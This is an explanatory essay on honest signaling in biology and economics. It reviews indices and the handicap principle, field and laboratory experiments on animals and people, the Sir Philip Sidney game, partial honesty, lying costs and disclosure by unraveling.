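Maynard Smith and David Harper thought that an index, which in biology means a signal tied to quality by a physical constraint, needs no cost to keep it honest. When a spider shakes its web at a rival, for example, its weight limits how much the web moves. Every spider should shake as hard as it can, and the rival learns which of them is heavier.

Many supposed indices are less direct. A red deer stag's roar is deeper if his neck is longer, and bigger stags, which fight better, tend to have longer necks. Chisausky and colleagues point out that a stag could in principle grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter. He would then sound stronger than he was, but the neck would probably harm him more than the deeper roar would help. If so, the roar is honest because faking it would leave a stag worse off, and an observer who never saw a fake might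 wrongly conclude that faking was impossible.

Grafen had noticed a similar ambiguity. If a weak male could enlarge his ornament but would die soon afterwards, a biologist could describe this as something he can't do or as something that wouldn't benefit him. In 2015, Simon Huttegger, Justin Bruner and Kevin Zollman argued that the sharp line between fakable and unfakable signals is an artifact of the models. A typical handicap model lets any animal send any signal at some loss of fitness, while a typical index model makes some signals unavailable to some animals.

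As an intermediate case, suppose that sounding strong is worth 10 to a weak stag, but its attempts to fake a deep roar succeed only some of the time.

| Chance that the fake succeeds | Cost of an attempt needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 10 |
| 50% | More than 5 |
| 1% | More than 0.1 |
| 0% | None |

The first row is an ordinary costly signal and the last is a perfect index. In the rows between, the difficulty of faking and the cost together keep the signal honest, and a small cost is enough if fakes rarely succeed.

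Chisausky and colleagues still accept that true indices exist, but only where the signal directly displays the quality that the receiver cares about. A dance that requires great agility is an index of agility but not of skill at finding food, even if agile birds are usually good foragers, because an agile bird may have poor eyesight. Penn and Számadó would call a signal a "putative" index until someone has demonstrated the constraint that prevents faking.

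## What do tests on animals and people show?

If healthy males sing more than sick ones, and singing uses energy, then the song is both honest and costly, but it isn't necessarily honest because it is costly. To find out, a biologist would have to make a sick male sing like a healthy one, as Lachmann and colleagues advise, then measure what the male gained and what he lost in survival or offspring, not just in energy.

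Penn and Számadó found little agreement about how to test the handicap principle. They wrote in 2019 that very few researchers had tried to test Grafen's model, and that no evidence showed that any signal was honest because of its cost.

In *Why not lie*, Polnaszek and Stephens had pairs of blue jays play a signaling game and varied the cost of signaling. When the two birds' interests matched, the sender was honest whatever the cost. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived the receiver when the cost was low and did so much less when it was high. Cost can therefore deter lying in real animals. But the experimenters imposed the cost, so the experiment can't show whether natural signals have costs that deter lying.

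### Borrowed feathers

The male long-tailed widowbird of African grassland has a tail about half a meter long. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, tested whether females prefer such tails by changing their length. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, he caught nine matched sets of four males in Kenya. In each set, he cut one male's tail to about 15 centimeters and glued the removed feathers to a second male's tail, lengthening it by about 25 centimeters. He cut the third male's tail and glued it back at its normal length, in case the operation itself had an effect, and only put a ring on the fourth.

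He then counted the nests with eggs or young in each male's territory. The four groups had not differed significantly beforehand, but afterwards the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests. These males did not display more than before, so females seem to have responded to the tail itself. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others, which suggests the tail is not mainly a signal to rivals.

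A male wearing another bird's feathers in effect deceives females, so the experiment measured the benefit of a false signal but not its full cost. The male did not have to grow the extra feathers, and nest counts can't show whether carrying them shortened his life. Andersson mentioned other gaps in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Andersson 1982*. Without DNA tests, he couldn't check which males had fathered the chicks, and the experiment was too brief to show why females prefer long tails. They may prefer them because only good males can grow them, but the preference could also have begun as a way to recognize males of their own species.

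### Peacocks on a treadmill

Zahavi expected the peacock's train to make everyday movement harder. Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance* by measuring peacocks' oxygen use as they walked on a treadmill. They tested ten males in May, when their trains were 1.5 meters long, and nine in November, when the trains had fallen out and begun to regrow. They estimated from fitted curves that walking at 0.75 meters per second used about 21 watts more than resting with the full train and about 23 watts more without it. The birds' gait was the same in both seasons.

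A peacock's train is unlikely to make walking easier. Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that hormones may strengthen males' muscles in the breeding season, which would hide some or all of the train's burden. They also cite an experiment by Graham Askew in which the train did not reduce take-off performance.

Predators don't seem to single out males with large trains either. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* reviewed the literature and found no evidence that a full train puts a peacock at greater risk. In one feral population, the adult males that predators killed tended to have relatively small trains. This could mean that large trains are safe or that males with small trains were weaker to begin with.

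Számadó and colleagues cite the studies of movement as evidence against the handicap principle, because the peacock's train, its most famous example, does not seem to hamper the bird. Thavarajah and colleagues conclude more cautiously that peacocks have evolved ways to offset the burden, and that growing and displaying the train may still be costly. The results weaken Zahavi's original account, but they don't show what would happen to a weak male with a strong male's train, because each male had grown his own.

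### Wasps with false faces

Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have black facial markings, and those with more broken patterns tend to be larger and rank higher. The markings have no clear production cost that would stop weak wasps from evolving the same faces as strong ones. In 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered the markings with model-airplane paint. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, wasps with false patterns fared worse when rivals challenged them, while paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not make fights worse.

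Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that wasps detect a false face by comparing it with the way the rival fights. They painted some queens to look like the strongest quarter of the population, and treated some with a synthetic hormone that makes queens more dominant. In each of 81 trials, a queen spent two hours with an untreated stranger of similar weight. Each combination of paint and hormone treatment had about 20 trials.

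| Face | Behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Few attacks, stable ranks |
| Falsely strong | Unchanged | More attacks, less stable ranks |
| Unchanged | More dominant | Few attacks, but the pair often failed to settle their ranks |
| Falsely strong | More dominant | Few attacks, stable ranks |

A strong face thus provoked extra attacks only if the wasp didn't fight as strongly as its face suggested. The last group may have been signaling honestly, since the hormone made their behavior match their faces. In an earlier experiment, queens given the hormone dominated their rivals in 70% of trials.

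Punishment needs explaining, because the attacker also takes risks and natural selection won't favor punishing others for the common good. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the attacker acts in its own interest. A wasp that keeps fighting a rival that looks strong but fights weakly may discover that it can win, and so gain a higher rank than if it had trusted the rival's face.

This is the animal study here that most clearly supports the view that the cost of deception keeps signals honest. A strong wasp's face does her little or no harm, while a weak wasp with the same face suffers more attacks. Penn and Számadó accept that punishment can explain honesty but say it has nothing to do with handicaps. However, the experiment counted attacks and did not measure how many offspring the wasps had. Wasps also trust faces without a challenge in short disputes over things of little value, so a false face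 might sometimes bring gains that make up for the attacks.

Some animals that fake strength go unpunished. Pryke (2001), in *Sexual Selection of Multiple Ornaments in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, studied a relative of Andersson's birds whose males wear a collar that ranges from yellow to red. Captive males with collars painted red dominated males with orange, blue or no collars in contests over food, and even males with testosterone implants. In the wild, males with enlarged and reddened collars won and kept territories, while most with small, orange or blackened collars failed to.

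Pryke nevertheless considers the collar a reliable signal because it is costly to develop. Males with more pigment in their collars tended to have shorter tails, and tail length was the only trait Pryke measured that affected how many nests a male acquired. A weak male that grew a redder collar might therefore gain a territory but attract fewer females to it. The experiment couldn't measure this possible cost of deception because the males were painted and didn't have to grow the extra pigment.

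### Nestlings made to beg

An influential model by the biologist Charles Godfray explains honest begging by differential benefit, meaning that food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one. Part of the cost of begging in this model is direct harm to the chick, such as the loss of resources it needs for growth or immunity.

In experiments on several species, chicks that begged more had weaker immune responses. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, suspected that the experimenters had caused this, because they had often stimulated the hard-begging chicks more than the others and stress can suppress immunity. Most of the experimenters also didn't report whether the person measuring the immune response knew which chicks had begged more.

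To avoid these problems, Parejo-Pulido and colleagues took two spotless starling chicks from each of 29 nests and kept each pair together in the laboratory. For two days, both chicks heard the same recorded feeding calls and ate the same amount. The researchers fed one chick as soon as it opened its beak and made the other beg for about 30 seconds longer each time. The chick that had to beg longer begged for an average of 97 seconds an hour, compared with 27 for its nestmate and 59 for chicks in wild nests.

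The extra begging had no significant effect on any of 14 measures, which covered body mass, a stress hormone, immunity and the chemical damage known as oxidative stress. It could still have small effects. For one measure of immunity, the estimates ranged from roughly halving the odds of a response to multiplying them by nearly five. Harm might also appear only later in life, or in chicks that eat poorly, as some earlier studies found.

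Parejo-Pulido and colleagues say their result contradicts models in which honest begging must be costly and fits the newer trade-off theory, in which it need not be. But the result also poses a problem for the trade-off theory, because the long-begging chicks were doing roughly what a dishonest chick would do. If exaggerated begging is harmless, something else must deter a full chick from it. Loud begging might attract predators, deprive siblings of food, or disturb a full chick's sleep or digestion. Exaggeration might also gain a chick very little if parents judge its hunger in other ways too. The experiment tested none of these possibilities.

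A more direct test would make chicks beg when they are already full, but they won't do this voluntarily. Drugs that act like histamine may increase begging, but they also interfere with the immune system, one of the things a researcher would want to measure.

### Students with forints

Human experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter can set the exact cost of a lie. The forint game described earlier was part of a larger experiment in which Számadó and colleagues tested the costs honest senders pay against the costs of switching signals. They recruited 196 students in Budapest, and each group played 20 rounds of each of three versions of the game, out of nine in total. The signals were symbols with no preset meaning, so the students had to work out what they meant.

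Each version combined one of three ways of pricing the choice between signals with one of three prices for a high-quality sender's strong signal. If everyone had chosen at random, each figure in the table would be about 50%.

| | Honest signals | Responses that trusted the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra cost of the strong signal** | | | |
| None for either type | 49% | 50% | 48% |
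| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| **Price of a high-quality sender's strong signal** | | | |
| Sender receives 100 forints | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Free | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Sender pays 100 forints | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Receivers did better than chance only when the extra cost of the strong signal was higher for low-quality senders than for high-quality ones. It made no significant difference whether honest senders paid for the strong signal or earned money from it.

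However, the comparison was somewhat biased against the handicap principle, because the honest sender's payment varied by only 200 forints, far less than the 1,200 at stake. A larger cost might have changed what students believed about the signal, although the two-type test gives no reason to expect this.

Even under the best conditions, the students were far from perfectly honest. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weak signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong one. Some students were also more honest than their payoffs justified. When the strong signal cost both types an extra 1,500 forints, high-quality senders still used it more often than low-quality ones, though it cost more than they could win. Számadó and colleagues suggest this may reflect a general preference for honesty. Students also switched between the roles of sender and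 receiver, so they had reason to want a system that worked for everyone.

### Strict rules in religious communes

Anthropologists have used costly signaling to explain customs that seem wasteful, such as demanding rituals and hunting large game that is hard to catch. According to one version, strict religious rules show who is committed to the group. In a 2003 study, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found that religious communes with more costly requirements tended to last longer, but they did not find this pattern among secular communes.

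One would expect this if the rules kept out people who wanted the benefits of membership without doing their share. But a commune whose members were already devoted could also impose more rules without driving them away, and obeying the rules together might create devotion. To show that the rules worked as a signal, a researcher would have to compare what committed and uncommitted people gave up by obeying them, and what each gained from belonging. An uncommitted member who planned to avoid work might gain more than a committed one, and the rules would then have to be much harder on him than on the committed member to keep him out.

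Research on hunting faces a similar problem. If good hunters have high status, it may be because their catches reveal skill, which doesn't require the hunt to be wasteful, and people may also value the meat. Penn and Számadó list Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes's critical 2019 review of hunter-gatherer research among the objections to the handicap principle in anthropology. Other anthropologists have drawn attention to subtle, low-cost signals, which Számadó and colleagues consider much more important in human communication than the handicap principle would suggest.

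### The missing measurements

The results from the wasps and the students are enough to reject the claim that honest senders must always bear a heavy cost. What keeps most natural signals honest is less clear, because none of these animal studies measured both the gain from a false signal and its full cost in survival and offspring. Experiments that add a signal with glue or paint spare the animal the cost of producing it, so they can measure only the costs that come afterward.

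Researchers studying widowbirds would have to follow males with lengthened tails over several seasons, use DNA to count their offspring, and find out what a weak male would give up to grow such a tail himself. Those studying wasps would have to count the offspring of queens with false facial markings over a whole nesting season, so that the count included any benefit from going unchallenged.

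## How much must a signal cost when the parties share interests?

A nestling that exaggerates its hunger takes food from a parent that shares half its genes, so the nestling bears part of the harm. Honesty should therefore need less enforcement between relatives than between strangers. In 1991, Maynard Smith devised a small game to calculate how much a signal must still cost. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman who, as the story goes, was wounded in battle and gave his water to a comrade with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine".

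### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The receiver in this game is a donor that holds a resource only one player can use. The donor's fitness is 1 if it keeps the resource and 1 − *d* if it gives it away. The sender's fitness is 1 with the resource. Without it, a needy sender loses *a* and a healthy sender loses a smaller amount, *b*. A share *m* of senders are needy, but the donor can't see which. The sender can signal before the donor decides, and signaling costs it *c* whether or not the donor gives.

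Each player maximizes its inclusive fitness, which is its own fitness plus *k* times the other player's, where *k* is their relatedness (0.5 for a parent and its offspring). Bergstrom and Lachmann note in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997) that the players need not be relatives, as long as each has a stake in the other's survival, as mates do.

Suppose the donor gives only to senders that signal. A needy sender gets 1 − *c* + *k*(1 − *d*) if it signals and 1 − *a* + *k* if it doesn't, so it signals if *a* is greater than *c* + *kd*. By the same comparison, a healthy sender stays silent if *b* is less than *c* + *kd*. Senders are therefore honest when

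*a* > *c* + *kd* > *b*.

The donor must also want to respond in this way. Giving costs it *d* and gains it *k* times whatever the sender gains, so it helps only needy senders when

*a* > *d*/*k* > *b*.

The signal costs both types the same, but being believed is worth *a* − *kd* to a needy sender and only *b* − *kd* to a healthy one. The game therefore works by differential benefit, like Rayco's tedious form. The minimum cost of a signal a donor can believe is *b* − *kd*, which is what a healthy sender would gain by lying.

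Since signaling costs both types the same, a needy sender must bear a cost high enough to deter a healthy one. The equilibrium cost therefore equals the cost of deception, which helps explain why, as Kane and Zollman put it, the game has become almost synonymous with the handicap principle. But the honest sender's cost follows from the assumption that both types face equal costs. *One problem, too many solutions* drops that assumption in Godfray's model of begging, and some of the resulting honest equilibria have a negative cost for some chicks.

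### Shared interest lowers the price

Shared interest lowers the required cost of the signal by *kd*, because a liar bears *k* times the donor's loss. Suppose that *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2. The minimum cost of a believable signal is then 0.25 if relatedness is 0.25, 0.2 if it is 0.5, and 0.17 if it is about 0.67. Beyond that point the donor would rather give to everyone, healthy or not, so in this example the signal becomes unnecessary while its minimum cost is still above zero.

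A costless signal can be honest if healthy senders have little to gain from the resource. If *b* were 0.05 and relatedness 0.5, a healthy sender that took the resource would gain 0.05 and lose 0.1 through the donor, its relative. It would do better if the donor kept the resource, so a costless request would be honest. Maynard Smith said in his recollections for Web of Stories that he hadn't thought about such cases until they "fell out of the model".

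### When both would be better off without the signal

The table shows average inclusive fitness when *b* is again 0.3, relatedness is 0.5, half of all senders are needy and the signal has its minimum cost of 0.2.

| | Sender | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Needy senders signal, and the donor gives only to them | 1.2 | 1.275 |
| Nobody signals, and the donor always gives | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nobody signals, and the donor never gives | 0.95 | 1.225 |

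Both players do better when nobody signals and the donor always gives than they do with signaling. The signal lets the donor avoid wasting the resource on healthy senders. If senders lost nothing by signaling, this information would raise the donor's payoff by 0.025, to 1.325. But half of all senders lose 0.2 by signaling, and the donor's payoff falls by half of their loss, or 0.05 on average.

If the signal cost a needy sender nothing but still cost a healthy one 0.2, the donor would get the full 1.325. The sender would get 1.3, which is still less than it would get from a donor that always gives. So the signal's cost to honest senders accounts for all of the donor's loss but only half of the sender's.

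Honest signaling is stable even though it makes both players worse off. A needy sender that stopped signaling would get 0.7 instead of 1.2, because the donor would take its silence as a sign of health. A donor that gave to a silent sender would get 1.3 instead of 1.35. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that a sender cannot show that it has given up signaling altogether.

The price of the signal doesn't depend on how many senders are needy, but its value does. With the same payoffs:

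| Share of senders that are needy | What the donor does without signals | Who does better with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | Keeps the resource | Both |
| 20% to 33% | Gives it away | Donor only |
| Over 33% | Gives it away | Neither |

Both players gain from the signal when few senders are needy. Quanta Magazine (2013) therefore overstated Bergstrom and Lachmann's result when it reported that honesty has to cost so much that both players would be better off if the signal had never evolved.

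The two players can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the resource is worth only 0.5 to a needy sender, and fewer than half of senders are needy, so that without signals the donor keeps it. A needy sender would gain from being able to signal. The donor would lose, because it would get 1.2 from helping a needy sender that had sent the costly signal, but 1.25 from keeping the resource if nobody could signal.

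### When need varies continuously

Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen extended the game in 1992 so that each player's fitness without the resource could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Senders could choose how strongly to signal. In the honest equilibrium, each level of need has its own signal, so the donor learns exactly how needy the sender is.

Bergstrom and Lachmann compared this with a donor that receives no signals and decides only by its own need. Both players do worse with signals when relatedness is below √(2/3), or about 0.816. Between 0.816 and 0.866 only the sender prefers signaling, and above that both do. Full siblings, like parents and offspring, have a relatedness of 0.5. At that level, the donor gains about 0.010 from the information but loses about 0.031 through its share of the senders' signaling costs.

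Signals can become so costly because the cost has to deter every type that might lie, however rare. The value of the information depends on how often it changes what the donor does, so a type that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to that value. Yet it can raise the cost for all the common types, much as the weakest males do in Grafen's model of advertising.

### Saying less, for free

Senders can avoid the cost of signaling by revealing less. Some researchers had doubted that signaling theory applied to nestlings' begging, because of evidence that begging takes little energy. In response, *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) argued that signals with little or no cost fit within the theory.

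The reason is the same as for Sally, who could credibly say whether her ability was under or over 30 but not exactly what it was. If senders in the continuous game with a relatedness of 0.5 can choose between two free messages, "I need it" and "I'm fine", those whose fitness without the resource would be below 0.93 send the first, and the rest send the second.

A donor treats everyone who sends the same message as the average member of that group. It therefore gives to those who say "I need it" if its own fitness without the resource would be above 0.73, and to those who say "I'm fine" only if it would be above 0.98. The message matters only with donors between those two levels, who would lose 0.14 on average by giving. A sender whose fitness without the resource would be 0.93 would gain 0.07 from receiving it and lose 0.07 through its relative, half of the donor's loss, so it does equally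 well with either message. Healthier senders prefer such donors to keep the resource and needier ones want it, so nobody gains by lying, even though neither message costs anything.

| Relatedness 0.5, need varies continuously | Sender | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals reveal exact need | 1.083 | 1.260 |
| No signals | 1.109 | 1.281 |
| Two free messages | 1.117 | 1.283 |

The free messages are better for both players than silence, but only slightly, because 93% of senders say the same thing.

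Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, proved that many other groupings are possible, provided each group covers an unbroken range of need. In their example, senders are desperate, needy or healthy. All three can share a signal, each can have its own, or the needy can share one with either the desperate or the healthy. But the desperate and the healthy can't share a signal that the needy don't use. Grouping a rare type with a common one can greatly reduce signal costs for everyone, because signals no longer have to be costly enough to deter either type from posing as the other.

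### Some lies and some refusals

Free messages don't work in Maynard Smith's original game when *b* is greater than *kd*, because it has only one healthy type, and every healthy sender would claim to be needy. But a signal too cheap to keep everyone honest can still be partly informative in a hybrid equilibrium. This requires a donor that would keep the resource if it knew nothing about the sender, which means that

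*d* > *k*(*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*).

This condition fails in the example above, where the donor would give to everyone. It holds if giving costs the donor 0.3 instead of 0.2. The minimum cost of a fully honest signal is then 0.15. Suppose the only signal available costs half that, 0.075.

The strategies balance as they did with Rayco's shorter form. The donor is indifferent between giving and refusing when the share of signals that come from needy senders is

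*x* = (*d* − *kb*) / (*k*(*a* − *b*)),

which is 0.6 here. For healthy senders to be willing to lie only some of the time, the donor must respond to a signal with probability

*q* = *c* / (*b* − *kd*),

which is 0.5. Of 60 senders, half of them needy, all 30 needy senders and 20 of the healthy ones signal, and the donor gives to half of those that do.

The cost of the signal appears only in the second formula, so lowering the cost doesn't change how many healthy senders lie at equilibrium, but it makes the donor refuse more often. If the cost fell to 0.015, the donor would respond to only one signal in ten.

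| Giving costs the donor 0.3 | Sender | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| No signals, and the donor keeps the resource | 0.950 | 1.225 |
| Hybrid, with a signal that costs 0.075 | 1.075 | 1.194 |
| Full honesty, with a signal that costs 0.15 | 1.200 | 1.238 |

Quanta Magazine reported that in 2013 Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger offered partial honesty as a solution to two problems: full honesty costs too much, and it is hard to explain how it could have evolved. In this game, partial honesty solves the first problem only for senders. The donor gains nothing from the information, since it would do just as well by ignoring every signal, yet it still bears half of its relative's signaling costs. Partial honesty therefore always leaves the donor slightly worse off than if nobody signaled and it kept the resource. In this example, full honesty is better for both players than partial honesty or no signaling.

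### Which equilibrium would evolve?

The second problem is the main argument for hybrids. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman describe simulations of parents and chicks that they published in 2010. Strategies that did better than average spread through the simulated populations. Even where full honesty was the only equilibrium that could resist every rare mutant, populations were less likely to reach it than to end up with no communication. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting points led to honest signaling.

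Even when parent and chick were clones, so that neither could gain at the other's expense, many populations ended up without communication, especially if chicks were nearly always needy or hardly ever were. Similar failures occur in a simpler game, described by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, in which signals are free and both players always want the same thing. If there are two equally likely situations to report, practically every population evolves perfect communication. With three, about 5% of starting points lead to a system in which some signals remain ambiguous.

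Huttegger and Zollman argue that the high cost in the handicap explanation accounts for why honest signaling would last once it existed, but makes it hard to see how it could have arisen. This seems a fair objection to treating stability as a complete explanation, though it is weaker if a signal began for another reason and acquired its meaning later.

Kane and Zollman checked whether the result depended on particular payoffs. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signaling was possible, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting points led to honesty. Honesty evolved more easily when the signal cost little more than the minimum honesty requires. In a separate set of games, where signals cost too little for full honesty, hybrids evolved considerably more often than honesty had in the first set.

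They then made full honesty and the hybrid compete by giving chicks both a high-cost signal that could support full honesty and a low-cost one that could support a hybrid. In the vast majority of these games, more starting points led to the hybrid than to full honesty. Full honesty had the advantage only when the high-cost signal cost barely enough to support it and the low-cost signal cost almost nothing, in which case the hybrid is very close to no communication.

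These results agree with Wagner's for the education game but have some of the same limits. The simulations included no mutation or chance events, and chicks had only two levels of need. Drawing payoffs at random also treats every combination as equally likely, whereas natural selection and ecology would make some more likely than others. Kane and Zollman conclude that hybrids are worth looking for in nature, but they do not claim that biologists have found them. A hybrid could easily be mistaken for honest signaling with some errors. To tell them apart, biologists would have to check whether healthy chicks differ in how often they beg, and whether parents differ in how often they respond.

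### People and learning agents

In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in the laboratory. People played a signaling game in which the cost was too low to align the two sides' interests, so theory predicted that signals would be partly informative. The players did learn to communicate. The version published in 2020, *Communication without common interest*, cautiously concludes that partial communication can occur in these conditions. Human players bring habits of honesty and experience of language, so the result is weaker evidence about how begging evolved in nestlings.

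In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) used software agents that started without any strategy and learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) which actions raised their inclusive fitness. The sender could stay silent, send a weak signal that cost 0.25 or send a strong one that cost 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing actions at random in the first 50, and the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each set of payoffs. The table gives results for the learning settings that worked best.

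| Relatedness | Better choice for the donor | Runs in which the sender learned to stay silent | Runs in which the donor learned the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep | 83% | 97% |
| 0.8 | Give | 46% | 95% |
| 0.9 | Give, by a small margin | 82% | 48% |

When the agents were closely related, the most common outcome was a donor that gave without being asked. In the last row, where giving was only slightly better than keeping, another 38.5% of donors alternated between the two. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signaling.

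That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. They argue that a sender always does better by staying silent if the donor's action stays the same, but a signal is useful because it can change that action. A needy sender loses *a* by staying silent when the donor gives only on request.

The design also made the signal useless. The sender stayed either needy or healthy throughout each run, so the donor could learn from its own results whether giving was worthwhile. The agents based their choices on what both had done in the previous round, so the donor could not learn to respond to the signal it had just received. None of the three sets of payoffs met Maynard Smith's condition that the donor should want to help only needy senders. In the first row, the donor did better by keeping the resource even if the sender was needy, and in the other two, it did better by giving even if the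 sender was healthy.

The agents did find the equilibrium Bergstrom and Lachmann had identified in which a donor with a large enough stake in the other player gives without receiving a signal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compare this to primates that help care for others' young without being asked.

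## What keeps claims honest when sending them costs nothing?

A parent can trust a chick's costless signal if the chick would share in the harm done by a lie. Strangers can sometimes trust such signals too, if lying would harm the sender later. This can happen, without any burden on honest senders, when the receiver can check the claim later or will meet the sender again.

### Penalties

Suppose an applicant who falsely claims to have a degree gets a job worth an extra 1,000. Lying doesn't pay if

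*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that someone detects the lie, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain. If the employer catches one lie in ten, the penalty must exceed 10,000. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20,000. This assumes that liars keep what they gained. If those who are caught also lose the job, penalties above 9,000 and 19,000 are enough.

A bigger penalty is an imperfect substitute for better detection. A penalty of 20,000 deters an applicant with only 15,000 to lose no more than a penalty of 15,000 would. A bigger penalty also costs honest applicants more when the employer wrongly accuses them. If that happens to one honest applicant in a hundred, telling the truth costs an average of 100 when the penalty is 10,000 and 200 when it is 20,000.

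Someone must also have a reason to check claims. Suppose a check costs the employer 50 and always exposes a liar, and hiring a liar costs it 1,000. If nobody lied, every check would waste 50, so the employer would stop checking and lying would become profitable. Checking saves money only if more than 5% of claims are false. The result is a hybrid equilibrium in which 5% of claims are lies and the employer checks just often enough to make lying and honesty equally attractive. Doubling the penalty would not reduce the share of lies, because the employer would then check about half as often. To get full honesty, the employer would have to commit to a fixed rate of checks or give the job to someone who gains by catching liars.

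Punishing a liar can also be costly. A paper wasp that attacks a rival with false facial markings may win a higher rank, but a customer cheated out of a small sum may gain nothing by going to court. According to Fraser (2012), two influential accounts of animal signaling do not classify a signal as costly if costly punishment is what keeps it honest. Fraser considers this a mistake, which seems right if the label describes why a signal is credible, since punishment deters liars as any other cost of deception does.

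### When a bigger lie costs more

Lying can be costly even without a fixed penalty. A manager who inflates profits must spend time doctoring the accounts, auditors may punish large misstatements more heavily than small ones, and many people dislike lying even when nobody will find out. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) added such costs to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk.

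Suppose again that abilities run evenly from 0 to 100 and Sally wants Rayco's estimate to be 10 points too high, but that her loss is now

(estimate − *t* − 10)² + *k*(claim − *t*)²,

where *t* is her true ability and *k* measures how costly it is to lie. The table shows her choices in equilibrium, in round numbers, if *t* is 50 and *k* is 1.

| Sally's claim | Rayco's estimate | Loss from the estimate | Loss from lying | Total |
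|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 60 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Sally claims 60, and Rayco correctly concludes that her ability is 50. Telling the truth would hurt her, because Rayco expects her to exaggerate and would also subtract 10 points from a true claim of 50.

The exaggeration starts because a very small lie costs almost nothing. But unlike in cheap talk, each further point of exaggeration costs more than the last, and Sally stops when it costs as much as it gains. If *b* is the number of points by which Sally wants to be overrated, this condition is

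claim′(*t*) = *b* / (*k* × exaggeration).

The least able Sally tells the truth because she has nobody below her to outdo. Exaggeration rises to about 8 points at an ability of 10 and eventually levels off at *b*/*k*, which is 10 in this example.

But nobody can claim more than 100. In equilibrium, everyone with an ability above about 86 claims 100, and Rayco estimates all of them at 93. Kartik proves that when there is a highest possible claim, some pooling of this kind remains however costly lying is. He and two colleagues had earlier found that without an upper limit, even tiny lying costs can support full separation, in which people with different abilities always make different claims.

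If *k* rises to 2, a Sally with an ability of 50 exaggerates by 5 points instead of 10, and her loss from lying falls from 100 to 50. Rayco also learns the exact ability of everyone with an ability up to about 93. Increasing the loss from a lie of a given size therefore reduces what senders lose at equilibrium and gives the receiver more information.

Stock analysts whose firms also underwrite the companies they review face a situation like the one in the model. Kartik cites evidence that these analysts inflate their recommendations, and suggests that the more their pay depends on accuracy, the higher *k* will be. Credulous receivers can have a similar effect. If Rayco might believe Sally's claim literally, she has to worry that a wild exaggeration will push its estimate higher than she wants.

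In a laboratory game, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, burned money or both. Senders preferred the free messages. Cheap talk tended to break down only when the two sides' interests diverged further, and high types then began to burn money to back up their messages. Kartik's model fitted the results best.

Eilat and Neeman (2023) argue that a cost of deceiving people should depend on what those people expected, because a receiver who doesn't believe a claim can't be deceived by it. Rayco sees through Sally's exaggeration, so if she felt guilty only about misleading people, guilt wouldn't stop her from claiming 60. An auditor who compared her claim with the records would still object.

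### Claims that the sender can prove

As *k* grows without limit, exaggeration disappears and senders can only tell the truth or keep quiet. A diamond seller who can put the stone on a scale is in roughly this position. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom separately showed that even sellers of small diamonds would disclose the weight, using an argument economists call unraveling.

Suppose sellers sell closed boxes containing 10, 20, 30 or 40 apples, with each number equally common, and buyers pay 1 for every apple they expect to find. A seller can prove the number for free but can't lie about it.

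1. If all the sellers keep quiet, buyers pay the average, 25. Sellers with 40 apples do better by proving it.
2. Buyers now expect an unlabeled box to hold 10, 20 or 30 apples and pay 20 for it, so sellers with 30 prove it too.
3. The price of an unlabeled box falls to 15, and sellers with 20 apples label theirs.
4. Only sellers with 10 apples are left, and they get 10 whether they say anything or not.

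Vague statements don't help the seller. Grossman argues that if a label promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". This skepticism doesn't depend on competition or repeat business, so even a monopolist whose customers will never return does best to disclose everything.

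The argument fails if proof costs too much. If it costs 6, sellers with 20 apples stay silent, because they would keep only 14 after paying for proof but can get 15 when buyers can't tell them from sellers with 10.

Buyers must also know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Suppose half of all sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove that they haven't. Buyers will pay about 22 for an unlabeled box, and sellers with 10 or 20 apples can pass as sellers who haven't counted. Milgrom avoided this problem by assuming that the buyer can detect any withholding.

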